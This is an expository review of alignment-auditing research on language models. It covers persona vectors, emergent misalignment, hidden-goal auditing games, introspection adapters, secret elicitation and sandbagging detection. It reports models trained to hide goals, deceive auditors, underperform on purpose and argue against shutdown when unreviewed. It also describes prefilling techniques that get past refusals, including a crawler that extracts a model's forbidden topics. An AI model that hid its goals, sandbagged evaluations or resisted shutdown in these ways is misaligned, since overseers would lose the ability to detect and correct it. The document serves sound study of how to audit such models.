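A persona and a goal can lead to the same answer, so an auditor has to tell them apart by changing what would serve the goal. Suppose the travel assistant from the earlier example praises its favourite airline, and the auditor adds a note to the system prompt saying that praise makes customers book elsewhere. An assistant with only a cabin-crew persona will probably keep praising the airline, while one whose goal is bookings should stop and try something else. If the praise continues, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have the goal but not treat the note as true.

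Marks and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They held five grader biases back from training and introduced new ones at test time, and the model exploited both sets. These behaviours have nothing in common except that the model believes graders reward them, which suggests that it is pursuing a goal.

Personas and goals are not cleanly separate inside a model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction in the activations that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, the direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model plays an evil character, the same direction becomes strongly active for phishing. A persona can therefore have its own preferences, and an auditor who measures the default assistant's preferences may learn little about what the model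 would pursue in another role.

### How to compute a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents a trait, and an auditor can compute it from a plain description of that trait. The auditor starts with pairs of contrasting system prompts, such as one that tells the model to flatter the user and one that tells it to be candid. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five variants of each instruction and has the model answer 20 questions that are likely to bring out the trait, under both kinds of prompt.

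Some answers will not follow the instruction, so *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a judge model to rate every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. A pair stays in the data only if the answer meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores less.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the formula for the next step. Let h(x) be the activation at a chosen layer, averaged over all the tokens of answer x. If D⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait and D⁻ the set that do not, the persona vector is

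v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ_{x∈D⁺} h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ_{x∈D⁻} h(x)

Both sets answer the same questions, so most of what the activations encode about the subject matter cancels out. The auditor can add a multiple of v during generation to strengthen the trait. To measure the trait in a new answer, the auditor instead calculates how far the answer's average activation points along v:

h(x) · v / ‖v‖

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model fine-tuned to have an evil persona, this measure rises with the strength of the trait in the text. When the persona had a trigger, activation was strong only when the trigger was present. As with a probe, the auditor has to name the trait in advance.

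### When the outputs already show the persona

Zeng and colleagues tested how much the vectors add to ordinary reading. They computed vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, then steered each model towards each trait at several layers and strengths. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They called the remaining traits intractable, including any for which the method gave no usable vector.

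The full procedure took roughly 10 to 13 hours on one GPU for each trait. Zeng and colleagues also tried a quick screen that had a judge score the unsteered answers to 20 to 40 prompts. The screen gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Some of this agreement is automatic, because both procedures use the unsteered score and the same cut-off of 70. But an auditor who only wants to know which traits a model shows by default can evidently identify most of them from its unsteered answers.

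Steering instead shows what a model would do if someone pushed it. Exaggeration was among the most steerable traits in both models, but that alone doesn't make it a hidden disposition of either. The same problem affects the study's most striking result. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil answers needed for an "evil" vector, so the researchers took the vector from a publicly available version that someone had fine-tuned to put finishing a task above honesty and consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average evil score to about 62 out of 100. The standard deviation was 44, so some answers were very harmful and others harmless. Sometimes the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, and then refused.

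This shows that the original model can express a persona that the usual prompts do not bring out. It is only weak evidence that the model has any tendency towards that persona. The researchers did not try random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to this vector.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a better test, because the persona arises from training without anyone asking for it. It occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it harmful in many unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions.

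Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers with mistakes in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When a user asked the car-advice model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini.

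To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each feature and looked for those that made it misaligned. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction with the ten strongest features reduced misalignment.

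Wang and colleagues call the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm or satire. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining data, and that fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

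*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open-weight models, so the persona account doesn't depend on one company's model. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened those for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering aligned models with single features made them misaligned in up to 62 per cent of answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

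In most of these models, a grader could see the persona in the answers to the 44 questions, so an auditor would not have needed the features to notice it. The reasoning models' written reasoning also sometimes included explicit references to the persona, such as one model's mention of a "bad boy" persona.

However, Wang and colleagues also found cases in which the internal sign appeared before misaligned answers did. They mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were incorrect, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Their answers became misaligned only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the 44 questions too, but in other tests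 it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

This is the best evidence that white-box tools add something for personas, though Wang and colleagues describe the setting as relatively easy. They knew the behaviour in advance, had prompts that reliably produced it, and could compare the model with a nearly identical earlier version. They had also picked the feature because it controlled misalignment in models they already knew were misaligned. The black-box test was a standard set of questions, so a longer search by prompting might also have found something at 5 per cent.

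The researchers partly addressed the problem of prior knowledge by ranking the features again using only the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most. An auditor could feasibly have picked them out of that list, but could also have made the same mistakes with feature labels that AuditBench's agents made.

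Features can also help to describe a persona once an auditor has noticed it. Steering a model towards the toxic persona made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering towards a satire feature did produce factual errors. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them.

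### The 2025 auditing game

The main evidence on goals comes from a contest that Marks and colleagues held in 2025. One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please its graders and to hide that goal, partly by teaching it that graders penalise models for admitting it. Four other teams, who knew nothing about the training, then investigated the model. After a period of open exploration, each team received one of the model's 52 strange behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours that shared it.

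The teams had different levels of access to the model and its data. The three that could search a representative sample of the training data all gave the correct explanation and identified the 52 biases, while the team without the data failed.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The winning team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active. One feature responded to training documents about graders' biases. Once a team had found these documents, it could read the full list of biases or ask the model about them.

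Marks and colleagues found the incriminating documents equally well by entering the same sentence into a semantic search engine, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. This search worked without the model because the sentence and the documents both concern unwanted behaviour by AI systems. The autoencoder's result therefore doesn't show that it had extracted hidden information from the model, as it first appeared to.

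The autoencoder did better when the auditor started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate. Searching the data for similar text returns other recipes. But while the model writes the recipe, features for grader bias are active alongside those for cooking. Marks and colleagues switched the bias features on and off and found that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This white-box tool let the auditor connect the behaviour to its purpose, which was not possible from the recipe or the search results.

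Black-box techniques also came close to revealing the goal. When auditors prefilled the answer with the start of a hidden scratchpad, the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. User-turn sampling occasionally produced a question that bore directly on the goal. One of the researchers, discussing the work, said that getting the model to narrate what the assistant was doing had worked much better. With an empty prompt, 2.4 per cent of the model's texts revealed something about the biases. At that rate, an auditor who collects 100 texts has about a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one that does.

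The same researcher attributes the 2.4 per cent to adding the synthetic documents about grader biases late in training, and says the rate would be close to zero if they had been in the original training data. The documents may also have given the model a ready-made explanation of its own behaviour, which it could then reveal under pressure.

The result for the four teams is suggestive at best. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to data, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. A reader of the announcement by Marks and colleagues also doubted that this team was as good as professional jailbreakers. Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

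### Automated versions of the game

Language models can play the same game many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic team let an investigator agent chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. The agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the team ran many in parallel and used another process to combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability and semantic search were both important to the agent's success. The team had also used this game while developing the agent, so it may succeed less often on a new one.

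According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier agents succeeded when the sparse autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents about graders, and failed when it had been trained without those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have given them another way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to exclude this possibility with their natural language autoencoder. They trained it and a new sparse autoencoder only on general text, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it did not know about the original game. To win, the investigator's report had to establish that the model under investigation knew its behaviours exploited documented biases in graders.

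Anthropic reports that agents that could not search the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the autoencoder to the reply, and read descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

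Most single audits still failed, but repeating them would widen the difference. If runs were independent, ten runs with a 12 per cent success rate would produce at least one success 72 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for a 3 per cent success rate. The auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

The advantage depended on which training data the agent could search. When agents could search all of it, the natural language autoencoder still helped, but the sparse autoencoder did not. When they could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Agents with all the data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected a problem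 to have started.

Some details of the experiment favour the new tool. The tool's two halves began as copies of the model under audit, so they had already learned from the documents about graders, even though their later training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which could only help agents with white-box tools. The baselines did not include the scaffolded black-box tools that did best in AuditBench, so we don't know how those tools would perform on this goal.

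The descriptions also varied by layer. Just before the middle of the network, they mentioned the biases of reward models as a general idea. Two thirds of the way through, they often named individual biases but not the general idea, so an auditor who read only that layer would have seen a list of odd habits.

### Introspection adapters

An introspection adapter makes a model describe itself, so one might expect the model to state a goal directly. Shenoy and colleagues first tested their adapter on AuditBench. They report that the investigator agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with the adapter, 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best white-box tool.

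These comparison figures don't match AuditBench's corrected results, in which scaffolded text completion reached 58.0 per cent. They appear to come from the first release, whose training data had the fault described earlier. The adapter's own 59 per cent probably does too. The adapter may still be the best tool, but its one-point lead over the corrected figure isn't evidence of that, because the two scores probably come from different sets of models. Only a new run on the corrected models could show which tool is better.

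With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behaviour at least once. Shenoy and colleagues separately examined two transcript-trained models, one with Contextual Optimism and one with Hardcode Test Cases, that had never disclosed their behaviours when asked directly. With an adapter, these models described their behaviours in 22 and 26 per cent of answers. The questions did not need to contain the trigger, a considerable advantage over tools that read activations from fixed prompts. The rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent when the model used to train the adapter already had the behaviour.

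The adapter was much worse at finding a goal. Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the public copy of the grader-pleasing model, which is based on Llama 3.3 70B, and asked 100 general questions. The answers named 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one that the model had never been trained to show, compared with only two without the adapter. But even with the adapter, none of the answers mentioned that the model was trying to score well with graders.

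The adapter probably failed because it was trained to report one behaviour for each model, never a goal behind several behaviours. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. An adapter trained on models whose many behaviours serve one goal might do better, but nobody has reported trying this.

Two other tests produced partial descriptions. In the first, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher. A second model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, and one of the five was right in 57.8 per cent of runs. The answers revealed that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher. In the second test, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of answers from two models that do underperform, and in 15.8 per cent from AuditBench models that don't. It did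 not describe what the underperforming models do.

The second figure also shows how often the adapter is wrong. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false positives, especially on the original Llama model, where many of the behaviours the adapter reports come from its own training examples.

Even very small adapters work well. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions compared with no adapter. Such a small change could hardly teach the model a list of behaviours, so the model probably already has much of this information. Larger models also benefited more. On behaviours similar to those in training, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 37.7 per cent for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent for the one with 14 billion.

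Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, improve the training of these adapters. Shenoy and colleagues had only a few hundred fine-tuned models to learn from, and an adapter soon memorises them. WaXup creates more by averaging the weights θ of two models:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is between 0 and 1. The averaged model tends to show both behaviours, and the adapter learns to describe both. No further fine-tuning of the models is necessary.

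On the Qwen3-14B version of AuditBench, WaXup raised the share of correct self-descriptions by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31 per cent, which implies a rise from about 15 to about 20 per cent. The gain was largest, at 7.3 points, for transcript-trained models with the stronger concealment training. It was only 0.4 points for document-trained models with the same concealment training, because the ordinary adapter had barely worked on them either. In the Llama audits, by contrast, the transcript-trained models were the hardest to audit.

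These rates are not comparable with the 59 per cent that Shenoy and colleagues reported, because Boëlle and colleagues counted how many of 50 direct answers named the behaviour, with no investigator to follow up hints and make ten guesses. They also did not test the grader-pleasing model. Training an adapter on averaged models with two behaviours could in principle help it report several at once, but the training still includes no examples of an aim that the behaviours share.

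### Do goals favour white-box tools?

The result for natural language autoencoders supports the claim for one tool and one goal. The sparse autoencoder, also a white-box tool, didn't help in the same experiment. Its features identified individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the general concept. Plain chat was usually enough to find two of AuditBench's goals, Emotional Bond and Self-Promotion. In both, the model's behavior resembles its goal, whereas adding chocolate to a recipe doesn't reveal that the goal involves graders.

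The grader-pleasing model's goal is hard to find because its behaviour does not make the goal obvious. White-box tools helped where the model represented the goal while acting on it, as when features for grader bias were active while it wrote a recipe. If a model did not represent its goal this way, its behaviour might be just as puzzling, and these tools might have nothing to detect.

The documents about graders make the model an unusually favourable case. They supplied the text that the winning human teams found, and they taught the model a verbal account of its own behaviour. The tools may mainly have recovered the knowledge that graders have certain biases, and winning in the 2026 experiment required little more. If the model had learned to please graders only through reinforcement learning, there would have been no such documents to find, and its activations might not have contained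 a concept as clear as "known reward model bias". Marks and colleagues accept that the documents were plausibly important to all their techniques, including the black-box ones.

Access to the data explains much of the human teams' success, but not all of the later results. The agents with natural language autoencoders won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without searching any data, although they still depended on the data indirectly, through what the model had learned from it.

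A tool can reveal many of a model's behaviours without revealing its goal. The adapter named 16 of the 52 behaviours but not the goal. The natural language autoencoder helped agents identify the goal but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. The goal is more useful to an auditor, because a team that knew about the grader biases could ask the model for all 52, while the 16 named behaviours do not predict the other 36. Shenoy and colleagues did not test whether an investigator could infer the goal from the 16.

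An auditor who suspects such an aim can test for it without white-box tools by telling the model about a grader preference that the auditor has made up and seeing whether the model's answers change to match.

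## Is hidden knowledge easier to extract than hidden values?

Secrets should be easier to extract than values, because an auditor can check a secret against one correct answer but has to infer a value from the model's choices. Prompting has recovered some secrets almost every time. Far fewer studies seem to have tried to recover an implanted value, so there is little evidence on how hard values are to extract.

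### A secret word and a preference

The simplest hidden fact in this research is a single word. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without saying it. Each copy has its own word, such as "smile". The word never appears in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to imitate. It also learns never to confirm a guess, even a correct one.

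While the "smile" model was giving a hint, the logit lens assigned "smile" a high probability around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word. The researchers turned this observation into an automatic method. They applied the lens at layer 32 to every position in a reply and averaged the results:

s(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability the lens assigns to word t at position i, and N is the number of positions. The researchers then removed the words the model had written, since the secret could not be among them, and guessed the highest-scoring words that remained.

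The table gives the results in per cent. Every method had ten tries on each model.

| Method | Models whose word it found at least once | Correct tries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| Prefilling with no game before it | 15 | 2 |
| Prefilling after three turns of the game | 70 | 57.5 |
| A second model guessing from the hints | 95 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, top word | 35 | 16.5 |
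| Logit lens, top five words | 75 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35 | 12 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55 | 35 |

The lens reached 75 per cent only with five guesses per try. With one guess each, prefilling partway through the game found the secret word in twice as many models as the lens did. The most successful method was to have another model read the hints, so the word was easy to guess by playing the game.

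A preference gives the auditor less to look for. Suppose that the travel assistant from the earlier example only mildly favours its airline. Offered two equally good flights, it picks airline A 60 per cent of the time and airline B 40 per cent. A common model of choice gives each option a weight u:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

A 60 per cent share corresponds to a difference in weights of about 0.4. If an auditor applies the logit lens just before the answer, both airlines will probably rank high because both are in the question, as they would in a model with no preference. Only the gap between their scores reflects the preference. If each name is a single token, this gap at the last layer is exactly u_A − u_B, which the auditor can also estimate without white-box access by counting the model's choices.

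Prefilling does not help much here, since even a neutral model would name an airline. Counting the model's choices works, but it takes about 200 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 60–40 split from an even one at the usual 5 per cent significance level. About a dozen are enough for a 90–10 split. The auditor should also vary the order of the airlines, in case the model tends to pick the first. Whatever the split, the auditor must first think of comparing airlines, whereas the lens produced "smile" without anyone suggesting it.

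### Three kinds of secret

The secret-word models were the starting point for a broader comparison. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use three kinds of secret while refusing to reveal them:

- **A word.** Three copies of Gemma 2 9B give hints about "gold", "moon" or "cloud".
- **An instruction.** A copy of Llama 3.3 70B receives an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters, next to the user's question. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but refuses to decode it.
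- **The user's gender.** One copy of Gemma 2 9B treats every user as a woman and another treats every user as a man. Asked how much iron the user needs, the first gives the figure for women and the second the figure for men. Both deny knowing the user's gender.

A small auditor model receives one exchange with the secret-keeper, the output of one tool, and the kind of secret to look for. It gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. For the instruction, GPT-4 rates how close the best guess is in meaning to the real one, so those scores are not the share of correct guesses.

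The researchers used ordinary prompts to ask for a hint or for everyday information, and direct prompts to demand the secret. They tested the black-box techniques only on the direct prompts. Their version of user-turn sampling also involves prefilling, because the auditor writes the first words of the user's message, such as "Yes, my gender is:".

| Added to the exchange | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
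|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Word similarity | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature labels | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, nearest words | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| Prefilling | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
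| User-turn sampling | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

When the model was giving hints, three of the white-box readouts doubled the auditor's success rate at guessing the secret word. The same readouts taken from the original Gemma model lowered it to between 9 and 30 per cent, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. Lists of words worked best for finding the secret word, while the labels of sparse autoencoder features worked best for gender, a broader concept.

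On direct prompts, the white-box tools almost completely failed to find the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the activations may not contain it. This problem did not affect the other two secrets, probably because of where the researchers looked. They read the gender from first-person pronouns in the user's question and the instruction from its encoded text, both of which come before the refusal. For the word, they read the markers that open the assistant's turn.

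The paper's first version ranked white-box tools best for the secret word and prefilling-based techniques best for the other two secrets. The revision ranks prefilling-based techniques best for the word too. The new ranking is based on the direct prompts, which hurt the white-box tools' performance most. Even on those prompts, user-turn sampling succeeded only 7 per cent of the time, and ordinary prefilling matched the logit lens. So the result doesn't show that black-box methods are good at finding secret words. An auditor with white-box access would do much better by asking for a hint and reading the activations then.

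Prefilling often made the "gold" model complete the sentence with a wrong word, such as "secret", because training had strongly suppressed the English token. Asking for the word in another language didn't work by itself, but combining it with prefilling raised the success rate sharply because the model hadn't learned to avoid translations of "gold".

The high scores for the other two secrets need qualification. Anyone can decode Base64 without a language model, so although prefilling overcame the model's refusal, it revealed only what the auditor could already read. For gender, the researchers tried ten openings on a separate set of questions and kept the best. Their success rates ranged from 45 to 88 per cent, and guessing would give 50. An auditor who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which opening works best. An opening such as "Your gender is" also requires the auditor to suspect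 that gender is the secret.

Models instructed to deceive are harder to audit. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) reports that such instructions can lead both black-box and white-box tools to produce confident but wrong guesses.

### Topics that a model avoids

Prefilling can also expose knowledge that a developer has trained a model to withhold. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square in 1989, but when the researchers started its reasoning with "I know that", it described the protests in detail.

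They then built a crawler to find topics that an auditor might not think of. It sends the model a question about a sensitive topic and prefills the model's reply or reasoning with a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics. The model completes the list, and the crawler removes duplicates. It then makes six requests about each topic and keeps the topic if the model refuses at least three. Each topic it keeps starts another round. For DeepSeek-R1, the crawler found a range of subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan and human rights.

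A model's knowledge of the events of 1989 is distinct from its policy of not discussing them, which is closer to a value. Prefilling helped reveal both, but for the policy it produced only a list of candidate topics, which the researchers had to confirm by counting refusals. The method also works only if the model can name what it avoids. Rager and colleagues note that a model might systematically refuse a topic without having any general description of it as forbidden.

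### How deeply models hold implanted false beliefs

A model with an implanted false belief usually states it freely, so an auditor who knows the truth can find it by asking. It is harder to tell whether the model treats the falsehood as true or merely repeats it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested this by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

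The researchers compared three ways of implanting each fact: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the specific weights linked to the fact, and synthetic document fine-tuning. They then gave the models tasks in which the fact mattered but did not appear in the question. For example, a model given the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted and document-trained models usually applied the false fact, but the models with edited weights mostly did not.

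When challenged, the prompted models often gave up the false belief, while the document-trained models mostly kept it. In one test, the researchers told the models that someone had fine-tuned them on a falsehood and that they should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the belief for four turns, and the document-trained models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a test with Qwen3-32B.

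The models held the least plausible beliefs less consistently. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to find the error in a text. An auditor who used only one of these tests would reach the wrong conclusion about what the model believes.

Slocum and colleagues also used 200 general-knowledge questions to train probes to distinguish true from false statements. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. They did the same when the falsehoods were implanted by prompting, even though prompting produced only weak beliefs. Such a probe therefore doesn't show how firmly a model holds a belief, and arguing with the model was more informative in this experiment.

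The researchers also ran a stricter test of whether any single direction in the activations could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller Llama model and included 20 more that they did not implant. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five false recent events from before that date.

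The probe's success in this test doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was. The probe also needed other implanted facts with known labels, which an auditor would rarely have. It missed the most plausible falsehoods, but these are mostly reports of recent events, which an auditor can check against the news without access to the model's internals.

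### Few direct tests of implanted values

Few studies appear to have examined implanted values directly. Slocum and colleagues did not study normative beliefs, such as the belief that one outcome is better than another. Several AuditBench behaviours are value-like, and Szablewski and colleagues trained some models on false facts and others on food preferences. In the audits of the model that is sceptical of AI laws, the sparse autoencoder revealed the topic but not the model's position on it.

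The limited-parameter fine-tuning of Kane and colleagues is the nearest thing to a direct test. Two of the seven AuditBench models that it separated from the original Qwen model have value-like dispositions, one concerning AI laws and the other animal welfare. For the second, the researchers trained both models on examples that steer users towards vegan food. The method suits values because it relies on a comparison. The researchers compare models by the ratio

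R = e(p) / e(1)

Here e(p) is a judge's score for how strongly a model shows the behaviour after training a share p of its trainable weights. A high R is evidence that the model already had the tendency before this training.

In another experiment, Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review their replies. One argues against its own shutdown, which is close to expressing a value. The others ignore flaws in the user's reasoning, leave out risks, do only part of a task, or recommend harmful quick fixes. Each has a well-behaved counterpart. The researchers tried five prefilling attacks and five that recast the model as a character other than the assistant. These exposed the behaviours no more often in the misbehaving models than in their counterparts.

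Limited-parameter fine-tuning did separate the misbehaving models from their counterparts. With 5 per cent of the weights trainable, every misbehaving model learned to show its behaviour generally faster than its counterpart did. The researchers also tried the method without counterparts, by training each of the five models on all five behaviours. Four of them learned only their own behaviour almost as fully as they did with unrestricted training. The exception was the model that does only part of a task, a behaviour that none of the five learned well.

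Prefilling thus exposed two kinds of secret more than 95 per cent of the time but failed on a value-like disposition. The contrast is suggestive, but the comparison is unfair because the shutdown model has a trigger, whereas the models with secrets were using or refusing to reveal them in every test. The failure may be due to the trigger and have little to do with values. A fair test would implant a secret and a preference in the same base model, with the same trigger and expression rate, and give the auditor equally specific information about each.

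### Hidden abilities

A model can also hide its abilities. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, and a sandbagging model deliberately does badly on these tests. A hidden ability resembles hidden knowledge in that the model already has it, but to extract it, the auditor has to get the model to perform the task rather than state a fact.

For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had one team build five models and a second team try to identify which were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, unless the input contained a password. The password let the first team prove that the models still had the hidden ability. The other three models were not sandbagging, but two of them had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion.

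The investigators had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could not train the models, and then another 80 hours in which they could. The last two columns show their estimates of the probability, in per cent, that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it does | First phase | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking tasks | 93 | 49 |
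| Baobab | Overuses double negatives and repeats answer options | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Occasionally switches languages | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | A copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing | 95 | 95 |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase they wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Their numbers may be higher than their actual confidence, because the rules required at least 90 per cent for a sandbagging model.

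Reading transcripts didn't expose Cedar, since its errors were the kind a weaker model makes. In a practice game, the investigators caught a sandbagging model because some of its errors were obviously deliberate. That model had learned from examples written under instructions to underperform. The investigators also wrongly suspected Yew, a weak model that failed repeatedly, because they had expected more from it.

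The investigators also tried system prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that a sandbagging model would improve more than an honest one, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did. User-turn sampling, which had almost always revealed the user's gender, did not help here, and neither did direct attempts to get a confession. A model that has only learned to imitate a weaker one may have no description of itself as sandbagging. The introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues likewise raised some suspicion about such models but did not describe what they do.

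Probes were the best method in the first phase. The investigators built them from activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar scored high on many tests, and a later check showed that its scores fell when the builders supplied the password. The same probes failed on Oak, and double negatives caused false alarms in both Oak and Baobab. The investigators could not remove this effect and gave the probes little weight, although relying on them would have improved their predictions somewhat.

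After the game, the researchers examined Cedar and Oak with sparse autoencoders and found active features for programming errors, hedging and refusal. These look like evidence of sandbagging to someone who already knows the answer. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama model was for refusing unethical requests, even though that model refused nothing and was not sandbagging. An investigator could easily have mistaken that feature for evidence of sandbagging.

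Training worked better than any other method. The investigators repeatedly trained a model on a single correct solution to one test question and measured how much its score on the whole test improved. Cedar's scores rose above the level its password unlocked, and rose most on the tests where it had been holding back most. The investigators ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking tasks. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for the password.

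Some honest models also improved with training. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept it under suspicion. The weak reference model, which the investigators knew to be honest, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly perfect scores in tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the winning moves from the example. Training could therefore bring out a hidden ability more reliably than it could show that the ability had been hidden. The researchers recommend that developers train models on the test task before measuring a dangerous ability, so that the result doesn't depend on detecting sandbagging.

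Training has to match the task to restore a hidden ability. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking, and training the models to stop refusing requests did not restore any hidden ability. However, one worked science question raised Cedar's score by 17 points on hacking and 41 on tic-tac-toe.

The final game had two sandbagging models and one team of investigators, so the results can't give a general success rate. Models with a password may also be easier to unlock than a model that decides for itself when to underperform, since the latter might do well in training and underperform again later. The method also requires a correct solution to train on, which may not exist for an open-ended research task.

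## Does it matter how the disposition was trained in and how widely it is spread?

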